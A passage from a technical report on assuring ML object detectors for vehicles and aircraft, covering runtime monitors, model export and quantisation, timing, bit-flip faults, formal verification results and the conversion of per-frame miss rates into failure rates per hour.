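TRIM separates good frames from bad to some extent, since the error rate in the last row is much lower than the original 15%. But at that setting the vehicle could use only about one frame in five without an alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore call TRIM a lightweight supervisory signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

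The detector's own confidence did worse than chance as a warning sign, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with many objects contain both more misses and more high confidence scores.

### A safety argument for the monitor

A monitor that can stop a vehicle or let it carry on is part of the safety function, so the safety case has to include claims and evidence about it. The first claim is about what share of dangerous errors it catches. If a detector misses one relevant pedestrian in 100 and the requirement is one in 1,000, the monitor has to catch 90% of the misses. When TRIM is set to catch 90%, it raises a false alarm on 64% of good frames. The three runway monitors together caught 48% of errors, which would reduce the miss rate from one in 100 to about one in 190.

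Even these calculations assume that the monitor works as well in service as in the test. A monitor that uses the detector's own features can fail together with the detector, as box abstraction did under strong noise, so it is much less independent than a checker with its own sensor. The evidence must also include separate figures for each group and condition, as SMIRK's construction worker case showed.

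Guerin and colleagues stress that a monitor's measured performance applies only to one model in one operating domain. Retraining the detector changes its internal values, so a box built from the old values may reject good outputs or accept bad ones. The development team therefore has to refit and retest the monitor for every new version of the detector, and record which monitor version belongs with which detector version.

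Hand-written rules avoid some of these problems. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, required a pedestrian detector to report anyone within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They wrote the rule in a formal language and generated the monitor's code from it automatically. In 100 difficult simulated drives, the detector broke the requirement 31 times, and the monitor flagged 29 of these. In the two it missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, and no rule covered that.

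The result of 29 out of 31 is little evidence about danger, because the failures were breaches of the same requirement that the monitor checks. The monitor can flag when a tracked pedestrian disappears, but not when the detector never found the pedestrian, because there would be no track. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, but with so few drives, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of drives.

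### After the alarm

The benefit of an alarm depends on how the rest of the system responds to it. SMIRK's alarm kept the car from braking, whereas KGFP's alarm means that the detector has probably missed someone, so the car should slow down. If a developer connected KGFP to software that discarded rejected frames, the car would not account for the people in them.

*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an alarm should hand control to a fallback built without machine learning. Yang and Wang distinguish three responses. A fail-safe system moves to a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping. A fail-operational system switches to a backup that can continue the task. A fail-degraded system continues more cautiously, perhaps driving slower and farther from the car in front.

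The rate of false alarms limits which of these responses a designer can choose. TRIM's data has two frames per second, so at the 95% setting the monitor would raise about 95 alarms a minute. A car that made an emergency stop at each alarm could not complete a journey. If the car instead asked the driver to take over each time, drivers would soon learn to ignore the request. At this rate, an alarm could at most adjust something continuous, such as speed or the weight given to a second sensor.

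A designer can reduce the number of interventions by waiting for several alarms in a row, but this delays each intervention. Three successive alarms at two frames per second span one second, in which a car at 30 km/h travels 8 metres, more than a third of the 22 metres it needs to brake. Waiting may also help less than expected, because whatever caused one false alarm is usually still there in the next frame.

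Alarms are also useful after the drive. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a system should log any violation of its requirements that would invalidate the safety case. Yang and Wang store the input, the detector's output and the broken rule, and use them to retrain the detector or correct the rule. If the detector makes a miss and the monitor raises no alarm, the log has no record of it. To find these misses, the team has to save a random sample of frames without an alarm and have people check them.

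## From trained model to running code

Most of the miss rates reported so far come from running a network in the software that trained it. A vehicle runs a deployed model, which other tools have exported, simplified, rounded and compiled for a smaller computer. Each step can change the detector's boxes. The earlier results therefore count as evidence about the deployed model only if the team shows that the changes are small enough, or repeats the tests on the target hardware.

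Many of the errors are mundane. *TorchLean* (2026) lists some that earlier studies of deep-learning bugs found, including arrays of the wrong shape, mismatched preprocessing, a network left in training mode and different padding conventions.

A small difference in padding between the trained model and the exported code can cause detection errors. A layer that halves the resolution with a 3-by-3 filter needs extra pixels around the image. Some frameworks add them on all sides, others only on the right and at the bottom. If the exporter uses the wrong convention, each filter is applied one pixel away from its position in training. After three such layers, the offsets add up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pixels of the original image. For a pedestrian 12 pixels wide and 30 tall, a box that is 7 pixels off in both directions has an IoU of 0.19. The detector then misses a pedestrian it found before and reports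 a false detection beside them.

### The model description

The learning team gives the implementers a model description. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for aircraft, this description should specify every operation in the network, the order in which data flows between operations, and the trained weights. It should leave out anything that matters only for training, such as the learning rate. The paper also proposes including the largest difference allowed between the outputs of the trained model and those of the implemented model. A detector's description should also cover image resizing, colour order, the confidence threshold and the suppression settings, because these are often outside the network file.

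Teams commonly use ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that most training frameworks can export. According to Valot and colleagues, the ONNX definitions of some operators lack critical details, and the format does not specify what happens when a result is too large for its number format. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 127 + 1 could stay at 127 or wrap round to −128.

The meaning of an ONNX file also depends on the version of the operator set it refers to. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a language for stating properties to prove about networks, takes that version from the model file and requires an error if two files use different versions. Loading a file does not validate it, and ONNX's security documentation tells developers to call the checker themselves.

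The SONNX working group is writing a safety-related profile of ONNX, a restricted version with stricter definitions. According to Jenn in *SONNX*, the group aims to meet industrial and safety needs without diverging from the main standard. Restriction helps because ONNX is large. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) reports 193 operators, and a typical detector uses far fewer.

*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an offshoot of the project, shows what a strict definition involves. It describes each operator in words, in mathematics and by example. It then gives an abstract formal version and a concrete program, proves that the program implements the abstract version, and extracts C code from the program. The network it specifies this way is a single-layer logistic regression, so a verified detector is still some way off. The proof also does not cover the C compiler.

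### Exact and approximate replication

Exact replication means that the trained and deployed models return the same bits for every input. This is difficult because computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 at each step and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

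A convolution adds many such numbers, and a GPU adds them in an order that suits its hardware. To reproduce the result exactly, the implementers have to fix the order, the rounding rule, and whether the chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. The result can even depend on whether the compiler keeps a value in a register or moves it to memory. Valot and colleagues think it would take a great deal of effort to reverse-engineer a training framework in this much detail, and the work would apply to only one version of it.

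They recommend approximate replication, which allows the running code to differ from the trained model by up to ε and reserves a margin for that difference. If an error measure must not exceed R, the trained model's error must not exceed R − g, where g is the most that the difference could add to the error.

Suppose a detector's confidence threshold is 0.448, as in SMIRK, and the tolerance ε is 0.001. A pedestrian scores 0.4483 in the training framework and 0.4476 in the car. The difference is within the tolerance, but the car no longer detects the pedestrian. The team can allow for this in advance by counting every pedestrian who scores less than ε above the threshold as a miss. If the trained model misses 40 of 1,000 pedestrians and another 12 score between 0.448 and 0.449, the deployed model misses 52 in the worst case, or 5.2%, which is still below SMIRK's limit of 7%.

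The same reasoning applies to box edges. For the pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a box 10 pixels too far to the right has an IoU of 0.6. If conversion can move each edge by 2 pixels, the IoU could fall to 0.52. With 3 pixels, it could fall to 0.49 and the detection would no longer count. Valot and colleagues give a formula for this worst case, but it assumes the two boxes share a corner, so a team would have to extend it to all four edges.

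Non-maximum suppression complicates both calculations. A tiny change in two scores can reverse their ranking, so that a quite different box survives. The team should compare the candidate boxes before suppression and count the objects that the detector could lose if the ranking changed.

Valot and colleagues tested their method on two networks that estimate quantities for helicopters, one of which estimates the aircraft's weight. They compared the trained and deployed versions on 4,288 samples, with a tolerance of 0.008.

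| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, but fewer digits) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The tolerance looks too generous because its formula uses the model's average signed error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. The formula comes from a limit on R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. Suppose a model is wrong by +0.1 on one sample and −0.1 on another, and conversion moves each answer 0.01 further from the true value. The mean squared error rises from 0.0100 to 0.0121, but the formula accounts for a rise of only 0.0001. Using the average absolute error instead lowers the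 tolerance to about 0.003. The 16-bit floating-point version is then borderline, and the other verdicts stay the same.

### Graph optimisation and compilation

Before compiling a network, a tool usually simplifies its graph. It may fuse neighbouring operations so that the chip does not have to store the intermediate result, or replace a calculation that always gives the same answer with that answer. Cima and colleagues think it may be easy to prove that such rewrites leave the model unchanged, and *TensorRight* (Arora et al., 2025) presents a way to verify them automatically. But a proof that two graphs are mathematically equal does not cover rounding, so the team still has to compare their outputs.

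Pruning, which removes weights that seem to contribute little, changes the model and usually involves more training. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment in which pruning cut about 30% of a network's operations and its classification error fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. The two versions could still misclassify different images, so a team should verify a pruned detector as a new model.

The compiler then turns the graph into instructions for a particular chip. ACETONE, a code generator from the French research laboratory ONERA, produces plain, readable C. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (*ACETONE*, 2022) designed it to preserve the trained model's behaviour and make its running time predictable. It turns each layer into sequential code, so a reviewer can trace an operation in the model description to the lines that perform it.

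In the instructions for ONERA's *ACETONE*, the engineer runs the same inputs through the original network and the compiled C code, then uses a program to compare the outputs. The engineer can also choose how the code computes a convolution, for example with six nested loops or as a matrix multiplication. The choice can change rounding and speed, so it belongs in the records.

Code generators don't support every network. None of the generators Valot and colleagues considered supported a key operator in the weight estimator, so they rebuilt that model by hand. They also had to edit the exported ONNX files so that the generators could process them. The comparison must start from the original trained model, because starting from the edited file would hide any editing mistakes.

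A team must also decide how far to trust each tool. In aviation, if a tool replaces or automates required work and nobody verifies its output, the team has to qualify it, which means collecting evidence that it is reliable for its purpose. Qualifying a whole training framework is hardly realistic. In TensorFlow, for example, Cima and colleagues counted more than 9,500 C++ files and 3,000 Python files in April 2021.

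One suggestion is to measure the final model's performance directly on the target platform, so that less depends on the tools used to produce it. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* describes a similar procedure, in which engineers rerun the design test set on the target and add tests of time, memory and power. The results then depend on the small program that compares the outputs, which will report perfect agreement if it loads the same file twice by mistake. The team can check for this by giving it a model with a few deliberately altered weights and confirming that it reports a difference.

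### Rounding to eight bits

Training usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. Many embedded chips compute much faster with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. Converting numbers to such a format is called quantisation. The usual method spreads the 256 values evenly over a range, so the step between neighbours is the width of the range divided by 255.

If a layer's activations lie between 0 and 6, the 8-bit quantization step is 6/255 = 0.0235. A value of 3.10 becomes 132 steps, or 3.106, an error of only 0.006. If one unusual image produces an activation of 60 and the tool widens the range to include it, the step becomes 0.235, and every value below about 0.118 rounds to zero. If a distant pedestrian produces only weak activations in that layer, they may all be rounded to zero.

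In static quantisation, the team chooses the ranges beforehand by running sample images through the network. These images need the same care as training data. If they all show daylight, headlights at night might produce an activation of 9 where the range ends at 6, and the chip would cut it to 6. Dynamic quantisation calculates the ranges for each input, which takes extra time. Cima and colleagues favour simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it and the team verifies a model that already includes most of the rounding's effects.

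In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) set a single limit on the combined error from import, quantisation, optimisation and code generation during conversion. Their network estimates the angle of a motor from electrical measurements, and the limit is 1 degree, or about 0.017 in the network's output. After conversion, over 95% of the differences in output were within 0.005.

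This is encouraging, but a limit on the total error also applies to the other 5%, and they do not state the largest difference there. They assumed that code generation worked correctly and did not analyse its error. Their second criterion, a mean squared error of at most 0.005, is much looser than the first because it allows a typical error of about 0.07, or 4 degrees. The measured mean squared error was far smaller, at 0.0000029.

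Both this network and the helicopter models output only one or two numbers, so the results do not show how many pedestrians a detector loses through rounding. A team can find out by running both versions on the same images and matching their results object by object. An invented example with 1,000 pedestrians shows why this is necessary:

| | Deployed model finds them | Deployed model misses them |
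|---|---|---|
| Trained model finds them | 930 | 20 |
| Trained model misses them | 20 | 30 |

Both versions find 95% of the pedestrians and could have almost identical average precision, but the converted version misses 20 people whom the trained one found. If 15 of them are crouching, the deployed detector has a weakness that the trained one did not. A list of the missed objects, with each one's distance, pose, clothing and lighting, and of any new false detections is therefore more useful than the overall figures. The team may also have to reset the confidence threshold, because rounding can shift the scores.

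### Timing

A correct box that arrives too late is no better than a missed detection, so engineers need the worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long the code can take. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) points out that fast execution alone is not enough, and converts networks into C code written so that a program can calculate this limit without running the code.

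Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) spread a network based on the image classifier GoogLeNet over four processor cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*. This lowered the calculated limit on its running time from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles, or 8%. The gain was small because two early layers accounted for 83% of the original total and ran sequentially. For the part that the cores could share, the calculated gain was 46%, but the gain measured on a real four-core chip was 31% because the cores sometimes had to wait for one another.

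Two gaps remain between this calculation and a guarantee. The analysis tool could not model the chip used in the experiment, so the limit applies to a different, simpler processor. Cores that share memory can also slow one another down, and the study covered this only with a safety margin. In one of ten measured runs, a layer took far longer than in the other nine, and ten runs cannot rule out an even longer time. The calculated limit is also very long for a detector. At a billion cycles per second, 26.8 billion cycles would take about 27 seconds, while SMIRK had to process ten images per second.

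GPUs are fast enough but harder to analyse. In an appendix to the report by Cima and colleagues, Daedalean says it prefers chips whose circuits it can configure itself, because GPU makers keep the details of scheduling secret and a GPU may change its clock speed with temperature. Two GPUs sold as the same product can also differ in timing, because the maker may have disabled different regions of each. One advantage, according to Daedalean, is that a detector gives the GPU a small number of regular tasks, which engineers can measure systematically.

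Timing measurements should be taken with the computer hot and under full load, running everything that will share the chip in service, such as a runtime monitor or a second network. If a frame still misses its deadline, the vehicle needs a rule for handling the late result. Treating it as an empty road would be dangerous.

Removing duplicate boxes adds a delay that depends on the scene. A simple implementation may compare every pair of candidate boxes above the confidence threshold, which takes up to 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes, 499,500 for 1,000, and about 35 million for all 8,400 candidates in the YOLO26 example. The slowest frames can therefore be those with the most people. Lowering the threshold also leaves more boxes to compare.

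Developers can limit the work of suppression by keeping only the highest-scoring boxes beforehand. This limit affects safety, because in a crowd it could remove the only box around a partly hidden child. The team therefore has to test it on the most crowded scenes in the operating domain. A detector with a one-to-one head, such as YOLO26's default head, avoids the problem.

### Flipped bits

Even correct code can give a wrong answer if radiation or a worn component flips a bit in memory. The effect depends on which bit flips. For a weight of 0.5 in 32-bit floating point, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 0.00000006. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

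A number that large can spread through the later layers until the scores are no longer valid numbers. In standard floating-point arithmetic, testing whether an invalid number exceeds a threshold always returns false, so the software would discard every box and return an empty list without crashing or raising an alarm. A simple check for invalid numbers would catch this error, but not a bit flip that leaves the scores plausible.

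Eight-bit weights limit the damage from a bit flip, because no single flip can change a stored value by more than 128 steps. For example, flipping the sign bit of 64 gives −64. The scale factors that convert steps back into ordinary numbers usually remain in floating point, so they need separate protection.

Engineers measure the risk by fault injection. They run an image through the detector, flip one bit in a weight or activation, run the image again and compare the boxes with those from the fault-free run. They must not compare them with the labels instead, because that would also count objects the detector misses without a fault. A flip is harmful if, without any error signal, it makes a relevant object disappear or a dangerous false detection appear.

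Testing a flip of every bit is impractical. SMIRK's YOLOv5s has about 7.5 million parameters, or 240 million bits at 32 bits each. Testing each flip on 100 images would take 24 billion runs, or nearly eight years at 100 runs per second. Engineers therefore test a random sample of flips. If 3,000 flips cause no harm, the share of all flips that are harmful is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But only about 94 of those 3,000 would hit the highest exponent bit, so the report should give separate results for each bit position and layer. To get a failure rate, the team also has to multiply the harmful share by how often bits flip in the chosen hardware.

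Range limits reduce the effect of very large errors. The team records the smallest and largest activations of each layer on the training images. In operation, the software replaces any value outside those limits with the nearest limit or zero. If a layer's normal range is 0 to 12 and a fault produces 10³⁰, the next layer receives 12 or 0. That value is still wrong, but among thousands of ordinary values it often makes little difference.

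The method cannot correct an error within the normal range, such as a 3 that becomes 11. It may also alter correct values in an unfamiliar scene, so the team has to measure the miss rate with the limits switched on and no faults present. A flipped weight needs another remedy because it affects every frame until the computer reloads the weight. Memory that corrects single-bit errors, or a regular checksum over the stored weights, can handle such flips, and duplicated hardware can catch some of the remaining faults.

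### Which versions belong together

A test result applies only to the combination of model, software and hardware that was tested. Configuration control means recording that combination and repeating the affected work when any part of it changes. For a detector, the record has to include more than the source code and the weights.

| Change | What the team has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Training images or labels | Data checks, then retraining and everything that follows from it |
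| Weights | Verification, comparison with the deployed model, threshold, monitor, quantisation ranges, activation limits and fault injection |
| Confidence threshold or suppression settings | Counts of missed and false detections, and timing in crowded scenes |
| Exporter, operator set or graph optimiser | Object-by-object comparison and timing |
| Images used to choose quantisation ranges | Object-by-object comparison, threshold and monitor tests |
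| Compiler, its options, or the GPU driver | Output comparison and timing on the target |
| Computer or chip revision | Output comparison, timing and the analysis of hardware faults |
| Camera or image preprocessing | Data checks and verification, and possibly retraining |

The running code can change without anyone editing a file. Cima and colleagues explain that a framework may time several versions of a convolution when it starts and choose the fastest. Two cars with the same software could then run different instructions. Developers can prevent this by making the choice when they build the software and storing it with the rest of the configuration. The developers of the verified operators warn that replaying their proofs requires particular versions of the tools.

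Retraining invalidates the most evidence, even if the new network has the same structure and a better average score. The new weights may miss different people, so the count of objects missed by both the detector and a second channel is out of date. Scholz and colleagues require the safety assumptions to be reassessed after every model update.

Some of the earlier safety work can be reused after retraining. The hazard analysis still applies if the vehicle's task and operating domain are unchanged, and so does the evidence for a code generator if the new network uses the same operators. A calculated time limit may also remain valid, since the computer performs the same operations with different numbers, but the time taken by non-maximum suppression can change. The developers can reuse the verification images only if they did not use the earlier results to decide what to retrain.

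Hardware may force a change that the team doesn't want. Daedalean notes that manufacturers maintain a GPU design for several years at best, while an aircraft can fly for decades. Manufacturers may also fix driver faults without announcing it. An operator who has to replace a broken computer with a newer design will need the original test images, the trained model and its reference outputs to show that the detector still finds the same objects.

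## What can be proved or calculated about a detector

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every image within a stated range, including images nobody has taken. A probability calculation can turn a count of misses into an expected number of failures per hour. Both depend on assumptions that a reviewer has to check separately.

### Intervals through a network

Most proofs about neural networks concern stability, which a standard on formal methods defines as the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes (ISO/IEC, 2023). An engineer takes one test image, states how far each pixel may change, and runs a program called a verifier to check whether any image in that range would change the output. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Such a proof is local, and ISO/IEC points out that it does not extend to other images in the test set.

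The simplest verifiers use interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every pixel value with a range and works out, one layer at a time, the range of every number in the network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describe each range by its centre and its radius:

1. At the input, the centre is the pixel's value and the radius is the permitted change.
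2. A linear layer, such as a convolution, calculates weighted sums. The new centre is the layer's ordinary output for the old centres. The new radius is the sum of the old radii, each multiplied by its weight without the minus sign, because in the worst case all the changes push the result the same way.
3. A ReLU step, which turns negative numbers into zero, acts on both ends of the range. For example, −0.2 to 0.4 becomes 0 to 0.4.
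4. The verifier repeats this up to the output.

Suppose a tiny network has two input pixels, 0.8 and 0.3, and each may change by 0.1. The first layer calculates their sum, 1.1 with a radius of 0.2, and their difference, 0.5 with a radius of 0.2. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. The last layer subtracts the difference from the sum, which gives 0.6 with a radius of 0.4, or a range of 0.2 to 1.0. But the sum minus the difference is twice the second pixel, so the true range is 0.4 to 0.8. If the detection threshold is 0.3, the score always exceeds it, but interval bound propagation (IBP) can't prove this because it treats the sum and difference as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same pixels.

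Ranges that are too wide never lead IBP to certify an unstable output, but they leave more cases undecided. The excess width grows quickly with network depth. For simplified networks without ReLU, Mao and colleagues prove that before training, the ratio of the true range to the IBP range shrinks exponentially with depth, and they find the same trend in experiments with ReLU networks. Developers can train a network so that the ranges stay tight, but this restricts the weights and reduces accuracy.

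A family of methods called CROWN gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. It bounds each number by linear formulas in the pixels instead of fixed limits, so the first pixel in the example cancels out, as it should.

### From edges to IoU

A detector's box may move slightly without doing harm, so a proof can allow some movement. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, try to prove that the box's IoU with the true box stays above a threshold, such as 0.5. Their method, IBP IoU (also known as VerifIoU), first uses an existing verifier to turn the permitted pixel changes into a range for each of the box's four edges. It then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have.

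Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels, the detector's box matches it exactly, and each edge of the detector's box may move by up to 1 pixel either way. The obvious way to bound the IoU is to bound each part of its formula separately. The intersection's area is between 64 and 100 pixels, and the detector's box has an area between 64 and 144. The union is the sum of the two boxes' areas minus the intersection, so it is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180. This gives a lower bound on the IoU of 64/180, or about 0.36, which is too low to certify a threshold of 0.5.

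No real box has an IoU that low, because the 64 comes from a box that has shrunk on every side and the 144 from one that has grown on every side. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that moving one edge of a box towards its true position never lowers the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. In the example, the worst is the fully shrunken box, with an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64, compared with 100/144, or 0.69, for the fully enlarged box. Since 0.64 is above 0.5, this tighter method certifies the box at 0.5.

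They tested both versions on about 40 synthetic pictures of a runway at Reykjavík, resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The table shows the share of boxes certified at an IoU of 0.5 when CROWN computed the edge ranges.

| Permitted change | Parts bounded separately | Lowest real IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.0004 in each pixel | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise of 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise of 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
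| Brightness change of 0.004 across the whole image | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness change of 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The better second step makes a large difference and takes negligible time compared with the first. With plain IBP in the first step, however, neither version certified any boxes. The noise is also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0008 is only a fifth of the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit camera records.

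The runway network has only six layers with weights, three convolutional and three fully connected. Its published layer sizes imply about 17 million weights, more than twice as many as SMIRK's YOLOv5s, but YOLOv5s has 191 layers. Depth is therefore a much greater obstacle than the number of weights, as Mao and colleagues' results would suggest.

The network outputs only the positions of a box's four edges. It returns exactly one box per picture, with no confidence score, so it cannot miss a runway by scoring it as background. That error caused most of the misses that Miller and colleagues traced. Cohen and colleagues leave non-maximum suppression and YOLO models to future work, although suppression can magnify a small change in the scores.

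Stability also varied during an approach. With a brightness change of just 0.002, the lowest possible IoU for a distant runway fell to 0.34. Cohen and colleagues leave open at what distance, and with what threshold, a runway detector should be stable.

An aircraft would use the box to crop the picture for a second network that locates the runway's corners. Other researchers had verified such a network, and it was fully stable only up to noise of 10⁻⁸, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the box. Cohen and colleagues take the smaller figure as the limit for the two networks together, in what they call a naive combination. Even that limit is too optimistic, because moving the box by one pixel shifts the whole crop, which changes the second network's input by far more than 10⁻⁸.

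### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition measures the progress of neural-network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs, including some on a cut-down version of the YOLOv2 detector. This version has a much smaller backbone than the original, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and returns five candidate boxes for each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, or 845 in all.

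The proof must show that, under any permitted pixel changes, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. This covers the kind of miss that the runway proofs leave out. Judging by the competition's published totals and scores, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved 66 of the 72 cases and found no counterexample to the other six.

That is progress on the YOLO family, but the proofs apply to the raw candidates, before non-maximum suppression, and do not limit false detections. The image is also far too small for road scenes. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 52 would reduce a pedestrian 190 pixels tall to about 5 pixels. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of ways to make detectors less sensitive to small changes, describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets.

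Results for the other networks in the competition suggest what helps:

- **Few inputs.** Three programs settled all 186 questions about small collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, each a quantity that describes the aircraft's state. Some of these questions originally took days, and the limit is now about two minutes.
- **Ordinary layers.** α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights but only convolution, pooling, ReLU and fully connected layers. Some of these properties let only one pixel change.
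- **Little width and depth.** The vision transformers in the competition had two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and their designers had replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind.

Training a network for verification also helps, but it lowers accuracy. In a separate trial on classifiers trained this way, the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and ran out of time on 5% of them. The share was 6.6% for one network and 14.3% for a wider version. When the permitted change was 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the standard version classified only 57% of small, unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier could certify 35%. Few teams would accept such a drop in accuracy in a pedestrian detector.

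A safety case that includes a proof also has to address possible bugs in the verifier. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the running code rounds, so a proof about the trained model doesn't automatically cover the deployed one. The team has to verify the rounded network or widen the verifier's intervals to allow for the rounding.

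### What a small pixel change leaves out

Independent changes to pixels describe sensor noise fairly well but camera motion poorly. When a car brakes and its nose dips, every outline in the picture shifts, and pixels along the outlines may change from black to white. Pixel ranges wide enough to include these changes would also include pictures of almost anything else.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) deal with camera motion directly in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. For a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway, an exact formula gives where each point moves when the camera turns or shifts. They use it to calculate how each pixel's value changes with the camera's angle, enclose the resulting curve between straight lines, and give those lines to a verifier. The verifier then checks a range of angles instead of thousands of unrelated pixel changes.

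Durand and colleagues had poor results. For a network that reports whether a runway is visible, they could certify 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and 1% when it turned by up to 1 degree. By comparison, the operating domain in the runway monitoring experiment by Dario and colleagues allowed roll and yaw of up to 10 degrees. For traffic-sign networks from the competition, Durand and colleagues could not certify any image for turns of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to 1 metre. The verifier ran out of time in 178 of the 600 cases, so the networks would not necessarily fail on every sign.

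All of these networks classify whole images and return no boxes. The method also assumes a flat scene with nothing in front of it, so it would not suit a pedestrian, whose arm may hide more or less of the body as the camera moves.

Nobody has an exact formula for fog, dusk or unfamiliar clothing, but an alternative is to train a network to generate the pictures. A benchmark in the competition joins a generator, which draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, to a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier varies only the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. α,β-CROWN produced proofs for eight of the 21 cases and counterexamples for 12, and left one unsettled. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can draw, so the safety case would need evidence that these resemble what the camera will see.

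Developers can work with full-size detectors if they accept a bound that holds with high probability instead of a proof. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes such a bound for systems that detect vehicles with a camera and lidar together. The software adds random noise to many copies of a frame, runs the detector on each copy, and takes the median result. A small change to the frame can shift this median only by a limited amount. If the total change is no larger than one standard deviation of the noise, the new median cannot be below the 16th percentile of the original results. So if the detector gives the vehicle ahead a score above 0.8 on more than 84% of the noisy copies, the median score will stay above 0.8 for every change up to that size.

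Huang and colleagues applied this in the CARLA simulator to a vehicle ahead that turns or comes closer. In the best case, they certified detection in all the tests with a turning vehicle, and a sufficiently accurate box in 53%. The bound applies only if the car also uses the detector's median output over many noisy copies of each frame, which multiplies the computation. It also depends on an assumption, tested but not proved, about positions between those they checked.

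### Nine frames in a row

Industrial safety requirements often limit dangerous failures per hour, so developers have to convert a miss rate per image into a failure rate over time. Kurzidem and colleagues did this for their factory person detector, which had a measured miss rate of 0.2518. If misses in successive frames are independent, the probability of missing someone nine times in a row is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. For eight frames the probability is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, so nine is the smallest number of frames that brings it below their target of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

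The target is a rate per hour, but 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per group of nine frames, so the two can't be compared directly. At 10 frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, or 4,000 such groups. If someone is always near the robot arm, the expected number of failures is 4,000 × 4 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.016 per hour. That is about one failure every 60 hours, or 1,600 times the target rate. If someone is near the arm only 5% of the time, the rate is still about 80 times the target.

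Even if misses were independent, the system would need 15 frames to meet the target. It could then take 1.5 seconds to detect a worker, who would walk 2.4 metres in that time at the speed Kurzidem and colleagues assume, 1.6 metres per second. If any single detection stops the arm, every false detection stops it too. At SMIRK's limit of one false detection per 1,000 images, this would happen 36 times an hour.

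The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Suppose the detector misses a share *s* of people in every frame, whatever happens, and misses the others independently with probability *q*. The probability of missing a person in *n* frames is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *qⁿ*

The second term soon becomes negligible as *n* grows, but the first does not change. If 1% of people wear something the network does not recognise, the combined miss rate does not fall below 1%, however many frames are used. To get below 10⁻⁵ even for one group of frames, *s* would have to be less than one person in 100,000. A test set with 7,532 annotations, many of them of the same people, can't show that *s* is that small.

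Kurzidem and colleagues state independence as a condition and equate it with having no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. But their detector missed some workers who were hidden or in unusual poses, and they class these misses as functional insufficiencies, so by their own account the condition does not hold.

Even temporary misses can undermine the calculation. Someone who ties a shoe for five seconds is in the same pose for 50 frames. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the probability of nine misses in a row is 0.2518 × 0.9⁸, or about 11%. That is more than 25,000 times the probability for independent misses.

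The team could avoid the assumption by counting how often the detector misses the same person in nine successive frames, but this needs much more data. If all 2,520 test frames came from continuous recordings, they would contain about 840 groups of nine successive views of one person. Even if the detector found the person at least once in every group and the groups were independent, the team could only conclude with 95% confidence that it misses the person in all nine frames in fewer than about 0.36% of groups.

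### Hours without a failure

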